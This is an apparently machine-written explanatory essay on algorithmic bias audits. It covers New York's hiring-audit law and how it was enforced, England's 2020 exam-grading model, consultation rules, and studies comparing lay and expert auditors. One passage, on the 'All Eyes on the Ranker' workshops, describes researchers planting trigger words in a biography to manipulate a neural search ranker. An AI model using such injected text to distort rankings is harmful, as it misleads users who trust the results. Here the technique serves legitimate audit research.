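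An auditor can try to diagnose where a disparity comes from, but the result also depends on what the auditor chooses to examine. Roy and colleagues tested a diagnostic meant to distinguish disparities caused by proxies (data that stand in for group membership) from those caused by the labels. It was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong list of proxies, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model caused the disparity, and it produced no warning of the failure.

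People who never applied are missing from the data too, and their absence can improve the result. In the earlier example, the tool selected 150 of 500 women. If 125 of the women it would have rejected give up on a badly designed form before submitting it, the employer has 375 female applicants and a selection rate for women of 40%. The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 1.00, although the tool still selects 150 women. The federal guidelines let agencies consider whether an employer discouraged applicants, but an auditor cannot detect this from the ratio alone.

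The table also counts each false positive as one error, whether it leads to an investigation or someone clears it in a minute without contacting the claimant. In Amsterdam, investigators could ask for bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. Lighthouse Reports says such investigations can be stressful or even traumatising.

A bias audit does not count errors as bias when they affect every group equally. A model that wrongly flags 30% of every group has equal false positive rates, and an employer who picks staff by lottery will have impact ratios close to 1. Both would do well in an audit, though neither practice is a good way to treat people.

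These figures also cannot show whether a system should exist. Someone may think a welfare office should not score poor people for suspicion even if the scores are accurate and equal. That objection is about what the office is entitled to do, so lowering the error rate would not resolve it.

### The case for standard measurement

The auditors' best argument is that affected people cannot see many of these disparities for themselves. In the first hiring example, the tool rejected 60% of the men and 70% of the women. A rejected woman knows only that she was rejected, as most applicants of both sexes were. Even if she compared results with twenty friends, the sample would be too small to show the difference reliably, and she would need the employer's records on hundreds of people.

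Auditors can also repeat their measurements and compare one year or employer with another, if they use the same definitions. And measurements give critics something specific to dispute. Gerchick and colleagues could show how fragile many of the New York ratios were because the auditors had published the counts, including the number of people with missing data. Lighthouse Reports could check Amsterdam's model against definitions of fairness that the city had not chosen, because the city agreed to run the tests and share the totals. Critics can check much less when an auditor reports only that a tool has "passed".

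Adverse-impact analysis is useful apart from the American law that made it common. The National Law Review points out that it is a statistical method, not a legal theory. Maurer (2026) reports in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* that experts advise employers to keep using it despite the change in federal enforcement.

A standard measure is open to manipulation. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor chooses whichever data or model gives the most flattering result. Setting the definitions, time period and pass mark in advance would make this harder and would also reduce honest confusion over comparison groups.

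Several of these gaps have simple fixes. Auditors can use the employer's actual pass mark, publish a range for each ratio, and report error rates as well as the differences between them, which would expose a model that performs badly for everyone. An employer can count the people who abandon its application form and note where they stop. A benefits office can check for biased labels by having staff re-examine a random sample of old cases without seeing the original decisions. This will catch careless or prejudiced decisions, but it won't help if the staff share the prejudice or if the office is measuring the wrong thing.

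Larger samples are harder to get, but the federal guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025), which concerns models used in education, suggests that researchers may have to pool data from several sites, since their test sets rarely exceed 2,000 people. But if one employer in ten uses a tool in a discriminatory way, the pooled figures may look acceptable, and the applicants that employer rejected will have no evidence against it.

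In the United States, one source of demographic data is also disappearing. New York's audits take their racial categories from a workforce report that employers file with the federal government. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the filing requirement, and in December the commission voted 2–1 to stop collecting the data (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Cities can still require employers to record applicants' race and sex, but employers will have one less reason to keep such records.

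Better data will not help an auditor measure errors in a group of five people unless it includes more people from that group. It also cannot remove the conflict between measures of error when true rates differ between groups, or determine how many unnecessary home visits are acceptable to catch one mistaken claim. An auditor can calculate how each option would affect each group, but choosing an option requires a judgement about which harms people should have to bear.

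## What audit laws and impact assessments require, and how they are followed

Lawmakers could make some of these judgements themselves by choosing a measure and setting a limit that every system must meet. New York City chose a measure but set no limit. Its Local Law 144, the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, took effect in July 2023. Employers must hire someone to audit the software every year and must publish the results, but they may keep using it whatever the results are.

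### What New York's hiring law requires

The duty falls on employers and employment agencies because, as *Null Compliance* explains, the city has no power over software developers based elsewhere. Most employers rent their tools, so they and their auditors usually cannot examine the model or its training data.

The auditor must be independent. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) disqualifies anyone who helped to build, sell or use the tool, and anyone who works for or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, since otherwise no employer could hire an auditor. The auditor therefore still has an incentive to please the client.

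The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined, but may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. If the auditor leaves one out, the published summary must still give the auditor's reason, the number of applicants in the group and their selection rate, so a reader who knows the formula can work out the missing ratio.

In the city's own worked example, an auditor divides 2,571 applicants screened by an imaginary tool into 14 combinations of sex and race. The only ratio below 0.80 is 0.789, for Native American and Alaska Native women. This group has 17 applicants (0.7% of the total), so the auditor could leave its ratio out. The ratio is also weak evidence of bias, because it would rise to 0.90 if the tool selected one more of these women.

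Employers must post the summary in the jobs section of their websites and keep it there for at least six months after they last use the tool. There is no central register. They must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, but a notice on the website is enough. Applicants may request another selection process, but the rule does not oblige the employer to provide one, though DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to "opt out" of the software.

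In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result would comply with Local Law 144 by publishing it. The employer might still face a lawsuit or a federal investigation under other discrimination laws, but the audit law does not let the city stop the employer from using the tool.

### Who decides whether the law applies

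In practice, employers decide whether they need an audit. The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, and the city's consumer department limited this to three situations: the employer relies on the software's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

Suppose two employers rent the same software. The first gives the software's score 40% of the weight and gives experience and an interview 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 40% and the interview 60%, so it doesn't need an audit unless it uses the score to overrule other conclusions. Someone who applies to both cannot see the weights. The research institute Data & Society raised this kind of concern before the rule was final, arguing in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker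 Protection* that the draft defined the tools more narrowly than the City Council had intended.

*Null Compliance* examined how employers used this freedom. In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, chosen mainly because they had hired Cornell graduates. The students searched as job seekers would, for up to half an hour per employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

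These low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law. An employer with no audit online might not use such software, might not know about the law, or might have decided that the law does not cover its software. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers sent only to applicants. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others should have.

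The 386 published impact ratios are poor evidence of how hiring software treats applicants in general. Only nine were below 0.80, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Auditors are not neutral, since they would gain business from stricter enforcement, but employers do have a reason to hide bad results. A discrimination lawsuit could cost them far more than the maximum fine, which is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. One employer had removed a report with low ratios before the study began and did not respond when the researchers contacted it.

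Another employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for New York jobs. This is the most direct sign that the law changed an employer's behaviour, but it does not show that applicants benefited, because human recruiters may also discriminate and the law does not require audits of their decisions.

### How the city enforced the law

The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. To make a well-founded complaint, a job seeker would need to know that software had assessed their application, that the employer gave the software enough weight for the law to apply, and that the audit or notice was missing or defective. The city received two complaints in the first two years, according to Hoodline (2026).

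In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review that called the city's enforcement ineffective. The Comptroller's staff had tested the complaints system by calling the city's information line. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached the consumer department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

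The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. Two complaints are weak support for that view, because most test callers could not register one. The department's then head had also told the City Council that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

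The department's own checks were also weak. It reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. One company may account for several of these, and the Comptroller did not have the power to rule on them.

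The city had relied on researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union to find employers, taking the 32 names from lists they had compiled. Those lists could include only employers that had published something, so the comparison between one problem and 17 leaves out every employer that should have commissioned an audit and didn't. The Comptroller's staff also looked for such employers in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints, sources the city did not routinely check.

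*Null Compliance* interprets the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint, while the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to give clearer instructions for complaints, train staff, track annual audits and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified.

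The department has since gained a new head, more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has made algorithmic decisions one of several priorities, and it advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. In October 2026 Levine set out a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. A bill introduced earlier that year would create a city office with an online complaints portal. More staff and a working portal would help, but employers would still decide how much weight to give the software and therefore whether they need an audit.

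Another review by the Comptroller found that the city also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, and that some risk assessments are voluntary (City & State, 2026).

Federal policy may also weaken Local Law 144, which leaves other discrimination law to deal with a bad audit result. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) criticises the federal government's attack on liability for unequal results. Burrows chaired the EEOC, which had begun applying such liability to hiring software. If employers have less to fear from a low ratio, more of them may be willing to publish one, but they will also have less reason to fix the tool.

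### An equality analysis that missed the students' objection

England's exam grades in 2020 show that an organisation can complete an impact assessment honestly and still cause the harm people object to. The government cancelled exams because of the pandemic, so teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. The government wanted national results to stay close to those of earlier years, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, expected the teachers' grades to be too generous. Ofqual therefore built a model to adjust them.

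For each subject, the model estimated how many of each grade a school should receive. It based this mainly on the school's past results, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. Suppose a school enters 20 students for chemistry each year and none has recently achieved better than a B. Unless this year's class had much stronger earlier results, the top-ranked student would probably get a B too, however good she was at chemistry.

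On 13 August, Ofqual published its equality analysis with the A-level results, the grades that decide most university places. It compared the gaps in grades between groups, such as by sex, ethnicity and socio-economic background, with those in earlier years. The gaps had changed little, and Ofqual found no evidence that the grading process had introduced bias.

This was a reasonable test of whether the process had widened inequalities between those groups. But a model that reproduces schools' past results will also tend to reproduce past gaps, so the test was likely to find little change. The model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, and students objected that their school's record had limited what they could achieve. The test was poorly suited to finding that harm. A strong student at a weak school could belong to any sex or ethnic group, so her grade could be unfair even if the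 group averages stayed the same.

Critics also found an advantage for private schools. The model worked badly for small classes, so Ofqual accepted the teachers' grades where a school entered about five students or fewer. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. These figures came from Ofqual's own report, so the regulator had measured the disparity even though its equality analysis found no bias.

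More than 12,000 people and organisations responded to Ofqual's public consultation in the spring, before it built the final model. But they could comment only on general principles, because Ofqual did not publish the full details of the model until results day. The Royal Statistical Society offered two independent experts as advisers, but they declined to join because Ofqual asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement that would have restricted what they could say in public.

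The government and Ofqual abandoned the model's grades on 17 August, four days after the results. Students received their teachers' grades, or the model's where those were higher. By then some had lost places at their chosen universities. Students had protested, lawyers had threatened to sue, and members of the governing party had objected, so it is hard to say which pressure mattered most. Unlike rejected job applicants, students could also compare the grade they received with the one their teacher had submitted, and thousands could do so on the same day.

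The replacement was also unfair to some students. Top grades rose sharply across the country, and students whose teachers graded strictly now competed for university places with those who had been graded more generously.

### Which rules require affected people to be heard

Few rules oblige an organisation to consult the people whom its system affects, and those that do usually leave it a way out.

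| Rule | Whom it binds | Duty towards affected people |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Organisations whose use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk | Seek the views of the people concerned, or their representatives, "where appropriate" |
| EU AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment | Mainly public bodies and private providers of public services, along with users of certain credit and insurance systems | Identify who is likely to be affected and how; consulting them is only a suggestion |
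| Council of Europe's assessment method | Nobody, unless a government or company adopts it | Involve affected people in the assessment, to a degree that depends on the risk |
| US federal guidance on high-impact AI | Federal agencies | Seek feedback from end users and the public where appropriate |
| New York's Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Notify applicants; no duty to consult them |

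The AI Act's duty is not yet in force. It was due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators amended the Act that year to postpone the duty to December 2027. The organisations it covers will have to describe how they will use a high-risk system, its likely harms, the human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong. Only the Act's preamble, which creates no duties, mentions involving representatives of affected groups. The duty will not apply to most private employers, although the Act will separately require them to inform workers before using high-risk systems on them.

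The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, gives affected people a larger role. Its method, published in 2024, makes engaging with them one of four parts of an assessment, alongside analysing the context, judging the risks and planning how to reduce them. An organisation that follows the method must consider whom to involve and what their answers changed. But the method is guidance, so an organisation can ignore it without penalty.

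In the United States, the White House's budget office told federal agencies in 2024 to consult the communities their AI systems affected. The 2025 guidance that replaced this refers instead to end users and the public. The difference could matter for a model that detects benefit fraud, because its end users are caseworkers. Claimants are still members of the public, but an agency no longer has to consult them specifically. Agencies can also waive the requirement in some circumstances if they record their reasons.

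State and city laws more often require employers to give notice. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people about the use of AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An applicant who receives a notice learns that a system exists, which is the lowest form of participation in the table based on Arnstein's ladder. Any further participation requires notice, since people cannot question a system they don't know about.

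One New York City law mentions feedback from workers. *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (New York City Council, 2026) orders a single study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. The study must include "any feedback received from employees" about the tools they use at work. The city could meet this requirement without asking anyone for feedback, and the requirement doesn't cover rejected applicants because they are not employees. The law expires when the city submits the report.

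None of these rules lets affected people refuse a system, a power that a few public boards have. Even the rules that require consultation mostly let the organisation decide when consultation is appropriate, whom to ask and whether to act on the answers. Ofqual's consultation would have satisfied most of these requirements.

### The case for checklists

Defenders of audit laws and assessments argue that they make organisations check something when they would otherwise have checked nothing. *Null Compliance* similarly argues, despite its findings, that New York's law is most likely to help by forcing employers to measure what their tools do, discuss the results and consider whether they need the tools. The employer that stopped using these tools in New York may be an example.

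However, New York's minimum requirements apply to the audit procedure, so a tool can meet them and still treat applicants badly. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of hiring tools that can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. *Null Compliance* suggests a minimum impact ratio, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. On its own, a minimum could make concealment worse, because an employer with a ratio of 0.70 would have another reason to say that its software falls outside the law. The paper therefore also suggests defining the law's scope by what the software does, so that employers could not avoid an audit by describing its role differently. A minimum would also penalise employers for chance results in small groups, like the 17 women in the city's example.

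The second argument is that checklists create records, and the evidence for this is stronger. Because employers had posted their audits, the Comptroller could show that the city had missed potential violations. Critics of the exam model found the private schools' advantage in figures that Ofqual had published. Records can also be used in court. Under California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, an employer's efforts to test for bias, or the lack of them, are relevant evidence in a discrimination case, which gives employers there a reason to test properly and act on what they find.

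These records mostly help people with time and expertise. The Cornell students often found nothing after clicking through more than 15 pages of an employer's website, and none of the reports they did find contained enough information for an applicant to decide whether to apply. Ofqual's report was detailed, but students could not use it to challenge the model before they received their grades.

Local Law 144 produces no record when an employer decides that the law does not apply. The city could fill this gap without auditing more tools by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to file a short statement of what the software does, how much weight it has in hiring decisions, and why the employer believes it needs no audit. Some employers would give false answers, but an investigator would then have a specific claim to check against the employer's hiring records.

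## How users and residents notice harms, and how their findings compare with experts'

New York's complaints system relied on job seekers to notice violations they mostly could not see. People notice much more when they can see a system's output and try the system again. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how ordinary users of services such as image search, machine translation and rating sites came across harmful behaviour, guessed at its cause and tested the guess together. The paper argues that formal audits have major gaps because some problems appear only in everyday use of a live system.

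Because these are cases in which users succeeded in noticing a harm, we can't use them to estimate how often people use a harmful system without noticing anything, or how often an expert finds the harm first. Later researchers asked people to look for harms, and a few compared the results with some kind of expert judgement.

### From an odd result to a tested guess

In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues used think-aloud interviews, diaries and workshops to study how users search for harmful algorithmic behaviour. Users' own encounters with bias strongly guided where they looked and how they interpreted what they saw, and talking to others helped them make sense of it.

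Users usually start looking for harms when a result looks wrong to them, and some results look wrong only to people who know what is missing. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* gives an example from Hawaiʻi, where public schools must teach Hawaiian culture and language. Asked about Captain Cook's relationship with the islands, ChatGPT answered that Hawaiians welcomed him at first, that tensions grew, and that he died there in 1779. It left out his attempt to kidnap the ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. Every statement in the answer is true, so someone who checked only those statements would find no error.

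Users then guess at the cause. In a preliminary study for *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a participant asked an image generator for "An African man and his car". The participant suspected that the generator gave people different objects depending on where they came from, and tried the prompt again with "in the U.S." and then with "in Africa". Experience helps people choose which explanation to try first. Suppose a woman with two surnames stops receiving a benefit. She may suspect a failed name match if a bank has already confused her records, whereas an outsider would know only that the payments had stopped.

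Users need to test a guess repeatedly because image generators produce different pictures each time. The interface in that study showed eight images per prompt. A user might see run-down cars in five of the eight images with one wording and in two of the eight with another. A gap at least that large would appear about three times in ten even if the wording made no difference. If the user ran each prompt five times and got the same proportions (25 of 40 against 10 of 40), chance would be an unlikely explanation. Experience makes the tests more realistic, since people can try the places, jobs and phrases they know. But people whose experience leads them to expect bias may stop testing at the first result that fits.

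Comparing results with other people adds tests and explanations. After seeing the student's post about cropping, Twitter users tried their own pictures, and each picture was another test. But people with the same complaint are more likely to reply than people with nothing to report, so even a system that treats everyone alike can produce a long thread of matching stories. The complaints about Apple Card limits spread this way before the regulator cleared the company. Groups can partly correct for this by collecting records systematically from their members.

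Many people subject to algorithms cannot test them. Anyone can give an image generator the same prompt forty times, but a benefit claimant receives one decision and can't apply again as a different person.

*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* argues that when a chatbot adapts to each user, auditors who test it with an empty memory can miss harms that develop over months of conversation. This claim is plausible, though the paper does not test it. Personalization also makes a user's complaint harder to confirm, because nobody else's chatbot has the same history.

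### What people find when researchers ask them to look

The WeAudit tool supports these steps. Users compare images from two prompts side by side, read other people's findings, write a structured report and discuss it. In the main study, 45 people used it over three weeks to audit Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Deng and colleagues then interviewed ten industry practitioners who work on generative AI. The practitioners found the reports useful and could imagine using the tool in their own work. This is weaker evidence than a corrected model would be. The study also did not give an expert team the same task for comparison.

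In the preliminary study of 11 users, most participants did not draw on their own lives until the researchers told them to, which also complicates the idea that lived experience makes people good auditors. Once they did, they found more to say about places they had lived and occupations they knew. At the start, the researchers had also given them examples of harm from earlier expert audits. Such examples help beginners, but they can steer people toward areas that experts have already examined.

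Another tool, IndieLabel, lets people audit software that scores online comments for toxicity. As *End-User Audits* explains, a user rates a small number of comments, and the tool predicts how that person would rate all the others in the test set. It then shows the topics on which the user and the software disagree most. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), lay users found problems that experts had already reported, along with some that had gone unreported. The overlap suggests that the users were not finding fault at random. The new problems are harder to interpret, because another team of experts might have found new ones too.

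In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared lay judgements with expert ones more directly. They recruited 110 people online to assess 13 government uses of AI, such as detecting immigration fraud and allocating housing. Each person read descriptions of up to three systems and rated how risky a mistake would be, from 1 to 5. The researchers had scored the severity of each scenario themselves, and they report that the participants' ratings followed theirs.

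Participants' ratings rose with the researchers' scores, but only weakly. For each one-point increase in the researchers' score, the participants' average rating rose by 0.14, or little more than half a point from the bottom of the researchers' scale to the top. The clearest disagreement was over software that evaluates teaching materials. The researchers gave it 1, the lowest possible score, while participants gave it 4.00 on average, slightly more than they gave housing allocation (3.86), which the researchers had scored 5. The researchers may have underrated what a biased tool could do to a school curriculum, or the participants may have overrated it. There was no record of actual harm to check the scores against, so the comparison measures only how far the two groups' opinions agreed.

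About 82% of participants named at least one group that the researchers expected a system to harm, but on average participants named only about half of the expected groups. They usually recognised risks to racial and ethnic groups but often missed risks to older or younger people and to parents. Here too, the researchers judged answers against their own list, so they counted any group not on it as a false positive.

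Participants did not always prioritize the groups they saw as at risk. They named veterans and parents more often as groups at risk than as priorities for the system's designers, and people with low incomes more often as priorities than as a group at risk. Jackson and colleagues see this as a gap between awareness and action. The questions may explain part of the gap, since participants could name several groups at risk but then had to choose the most important one to focus on. The reported differences were also small enough to be due to chance.

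The study shows how people reason about a system described to them. Participants had no working system to test and often had no personal stake in the decision. The researchers had also shown them example answers from Eric, a fictional social worker concerned with housing and jobs, which may have steered them towards questions of inequality.

Pranav and colleagues recruited sixteen queer participants, who had a more direct stake. They had backgrounds in fields such as language processing, computer vision and AI policy, but none had formal training in auditing. Working in groups of four, they filled in worksheets that divided harms into four kinds: what a system shows people, what behaviour it encourages, which contacts it creates or cuts off, and what terms it imposes.

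One group considered a free chatbot that sells advertising based on what users tell it. They pointed out that someone who mentions a gambling problem might then see casino ads, and that a queer user might see ads for conversion therapy. A table of error rates would not show either harm. The group that considered a therapy chatbot for queer youth also said the chatbot could be worth its risks for a young person with no supportive therapist within reach, a benefit that an auditor looking only for faults might leave out.

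These harms are plausible but unconfirmed, because the participants assessed types of system and did not test a product. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the worksheets may also have led the groups to similar answers. They had no comparison audit, so they say they can show only that the harms fit patterns already documented in the literature. But an expert who had read that literature could presumably have listed many of the same harms. The workshop's results could therefore mean either that queer participants notice harms auditors cannot, or that auditors could identify these harms but rarely ask about them.

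### A planted fault that users missed

It is hard to know what searchers have missed unless someone has hidden something for them to find. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) did this with a search engine they built on Wikipedia articles. In three workshops at the University of Glasgow, 21 participants searched for "famous doctor", first with an older method that matches keywords and then with a neural model that interprets the query's meaning.

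The neural model scored far higher on a standard measure of relevance, 1.0 against 0.09. Participants agreed that its results made more sense, but they also noticed that most of the doctors were European men, which the relevance score did not show, and asked whether all of them were dead.

Experts could also have found the skew by counting the men in the top ten results. The developers had scored the system only for relevance, which does not measure representation, but search researchers have other measures that do. The facilitators had first shown participants a Wikipedia search for "chemist" and pointed out the lack of women and ethnic minorities in its results. The workshops therefore show that people can recognise a kind of fault they have just seen.

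In the last task, participants searched for "Tylenol", the painkiller. The researchers had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the biography of a woman called Helen Keaney, which exploited a weakness in the neural model and lifted her page from 17th place into the top five. Although participants saw only five results and knew they were auditing the system, they at first accepted the ranking as genuine, and questioned the biography only after the facilitators prompted them several times to look more closely.

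Rezk and colleagues attribute this to trust. The neural model had given sensible answers earlier, so people stopped checking it. A specialist who knew about the weakness would probably have looked for suspicious words in the text, but no specialist took the test. A single planted fault is also not enough to estimate how often users miss such faults. Still, the result is a reason for caution about relying on users to monitor a system that is nearly always right, because they have little reason to check its answers.

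### Diverse raters and policy raters on the same images

The largest direct comparison is *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), by Rastogi, Teh and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind. It introduces DIVE, a dataset built from 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image that a generator produced from it. The pairs came from a public challenge in which people looked for innocent-sounding prompts that produced harmful images. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each pair safe or unsafe.

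Rastogi and colleagues then recruited people online to judge the same pairs. They divided the population into 30 groups by sex, three age bands and five ethnic categories, and recruited about the same number from each. After removing careless raters, they had 637 people. Each rated about 50 pairs, so every pair received about 32 judgements from people of varied backgrounds. Raters scored how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

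To compare the two groups, the researchers took the higher of each person's two scores and found the most common value for each pair. They treated this value as the correct answer and calculated how often the policy raters called a pair safe when the diverse raters considered it harmful. The policy raters' miss rate was high for images involving bias and lower for sexual and violent images. The exact rate depends on the score at which an image counts as harmful.

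Two automated safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, also had high miss rates on bias. Some of the pattern is visible without using the diverse raters as a reference at all:

| Type of image | Pairs | Policy raters and both classifiers said safe | All three said unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 307 (68%) | 16 (4%) |
| Sexually explicit | 300 | 115 (38%) | 51 (17%) |
| Violent | 250 | 87 (35%) | 21 (8%) |

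Participants in the challenge had submitted every one of these images as unsafe, so somebody had seen a problem in each of the 307 biased images that passed. Violence in an image is usually obvious to anyone, but people may recognise a stereotype only if they already know it. This supports the critics' claim that trained reviewers overlook harms that depend on cultural knowledge.

The size of the gap is less reliable than its direction. The researchers wanted images that divide opinion, so they favoured pairs with split earlier judgements, especially those that the submitter had called unsafe and most policy raters had called safe. A majority of policy raters had called about 53% of the original collection unsafe, but only 24% of the pairs in DIVE. In 366 of the 1,000 pairs, all five policy raters had disagreed with the submitter. Choosing the sample this way makes policy raters appear to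 miss a lot. The researchers used the same rule for all three types of image, so the selection is a weaker explanation for the difference between bias and violence, though it may have affected one more than the other.

A miss rate also depends on whose answers count as correct, so it doesn't show which group was right. Suppose the diverse raters call 40 of 100 images harmful, the policy raters call 15 harmful, and 10 images are on both lists. If the diverse raters' answers count as correct, the policy raters missed 30 of 40 harmful images, or 75%. If the policy raters' answers count as correct, the diverse raters missed 5 of 15, or 33%.

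In DIVE, the reference answer was itself contested. Agreement among the diverse raters was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On average, about 15 of the 32 judgements of a pair matched the most common one. Each rater scored how much they minded an image and how much they thought others would, and the researchers used the higher score. Raters tended to think that others would mind an image more than they did themselves, so some of the judgements were guesses about other people.

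Much of the disagreement was between people with similar backgrounds. Agreement was 0.26 among Black raters and 0.27 among white raters, hardly higher than among all raters. Among groups defined by both age and ethnicity, Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed most, at 0.33. Scores also differed somewhat between groups. When a Black rater and a white rater scored the same kind of image differently, the researchers estimated a 0.57 probability that the Black rater gave the higher score, where 0.50 would mean no difference. For women compared with men, the probability was 0.55.

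These small differences can still change a small panel's verdict. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five, about the size companies use. Of the 450 biased images, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (around 6%) that panels of everyone else would probably have passed. A company that ran only panels of everyone else would have no record of those images.

Other studies differ on which parts of people's backgrounds affect how they rate harms. Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, found that people from marginalised gender or sexual-orientation groups rated examples of bias as more severe, but found no similar pattern for marginalised races. Experiencing discrimination and having friends or relatives from marginalised groups also affected the ratings. Jackson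 and colleagues found no significant link between risk ratings and sex, age, income or minority status. If an auditor recruits one person from each group, that person often won't see what the group sees.

DIVE also does not show whether the policy raters missed harms because they lacked lived experience of them. Rastogi and colleagues did not know the policy raters' sex, age or ethnicity. These raters may have passed an image because they did not recognise a stereotype, or because they recognised it but their guidelines allowed it. Recruiting more varied raters would help with the first problem, but the second calls for different guidelines. Each pair also received about 32 judgements from the diverse raters and five from the policy raters. A fairer test would have given the policy guidelines to half of the diverse raters and compared the two halves.

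The participants in DIVE were online workers in Britain and the United States, fluent in English and educated to at least technical or community college level. The image prompts also largely left out some of the people most likely to have specialised knowledge, with only ten referring to disability and none to non-binary people.

The low agreement is a problem for companies, which usually want a single answer for each image. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies that had tried user audits. The practitioners worried that a majority vote could hide the bias they were looking for. If three of 30 raters use wheelchairs and only those three object to an image, the image passes by 27 votes to 3. Counting every objection would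 flag almost every image when agreement is as low as DIVE's. The company would learn more from the three wheelchair users' reasons than from their votes, and DIVE did collect more than 5,000 written comments. Whether three people can speak for a larger group is a separate question.

### What a fair comparison needs

The "experts" in these studies were a research team, a relevance score and a group of policy raters. None was an auditor with access to the records of a system in use. To find out whether residents notice harms that such an auditor misses, researchers would have to ask both to examine the same deployed system. Suppose a city uses software to rank applicants for public housing. The auditors would get the applications and scores. The residents would have their letters, their dealings with the housing office and whatever they knew about their neighbours' cases. Each group should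 use the evidence it would normally have, because the study should also test whether letters and conversations contain information missing from the records.

The two sides should spend equal effort. Pranav and colleagues' sixteen participants each spent half an hour on their analysis, or eight hours altogether. A three-month expert audit would probably find more than they did, and an afternoon's audit might find less, whatever the merits of either method. The researchers should report money as well as hours, since auditors cost more per hour and residents may need training first.

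If residents find nine harms that the auditors missed, a second team of auditors might also have found nine new ones. Only a trial with a second expert team can separate the effect of the residents' knowledge from the effect of having more people look.

The findings must then be confirmed by people who don't know who made them. An engineer may take a complaint more seriously if it comes from another engineer, and a campaigner may take it less seriously for the same reason. An editor could rewrite all the reports in one format, because phrases such as "my caseworker" or "statistically significant" would reveal the source. The people confirming the findings should include both specialists and residents, and should agree beforehand on what counts as a harm. Otherwise a panel of statisticians might reject a report of a humiliating interview because the humiliation didn't show up in the data.

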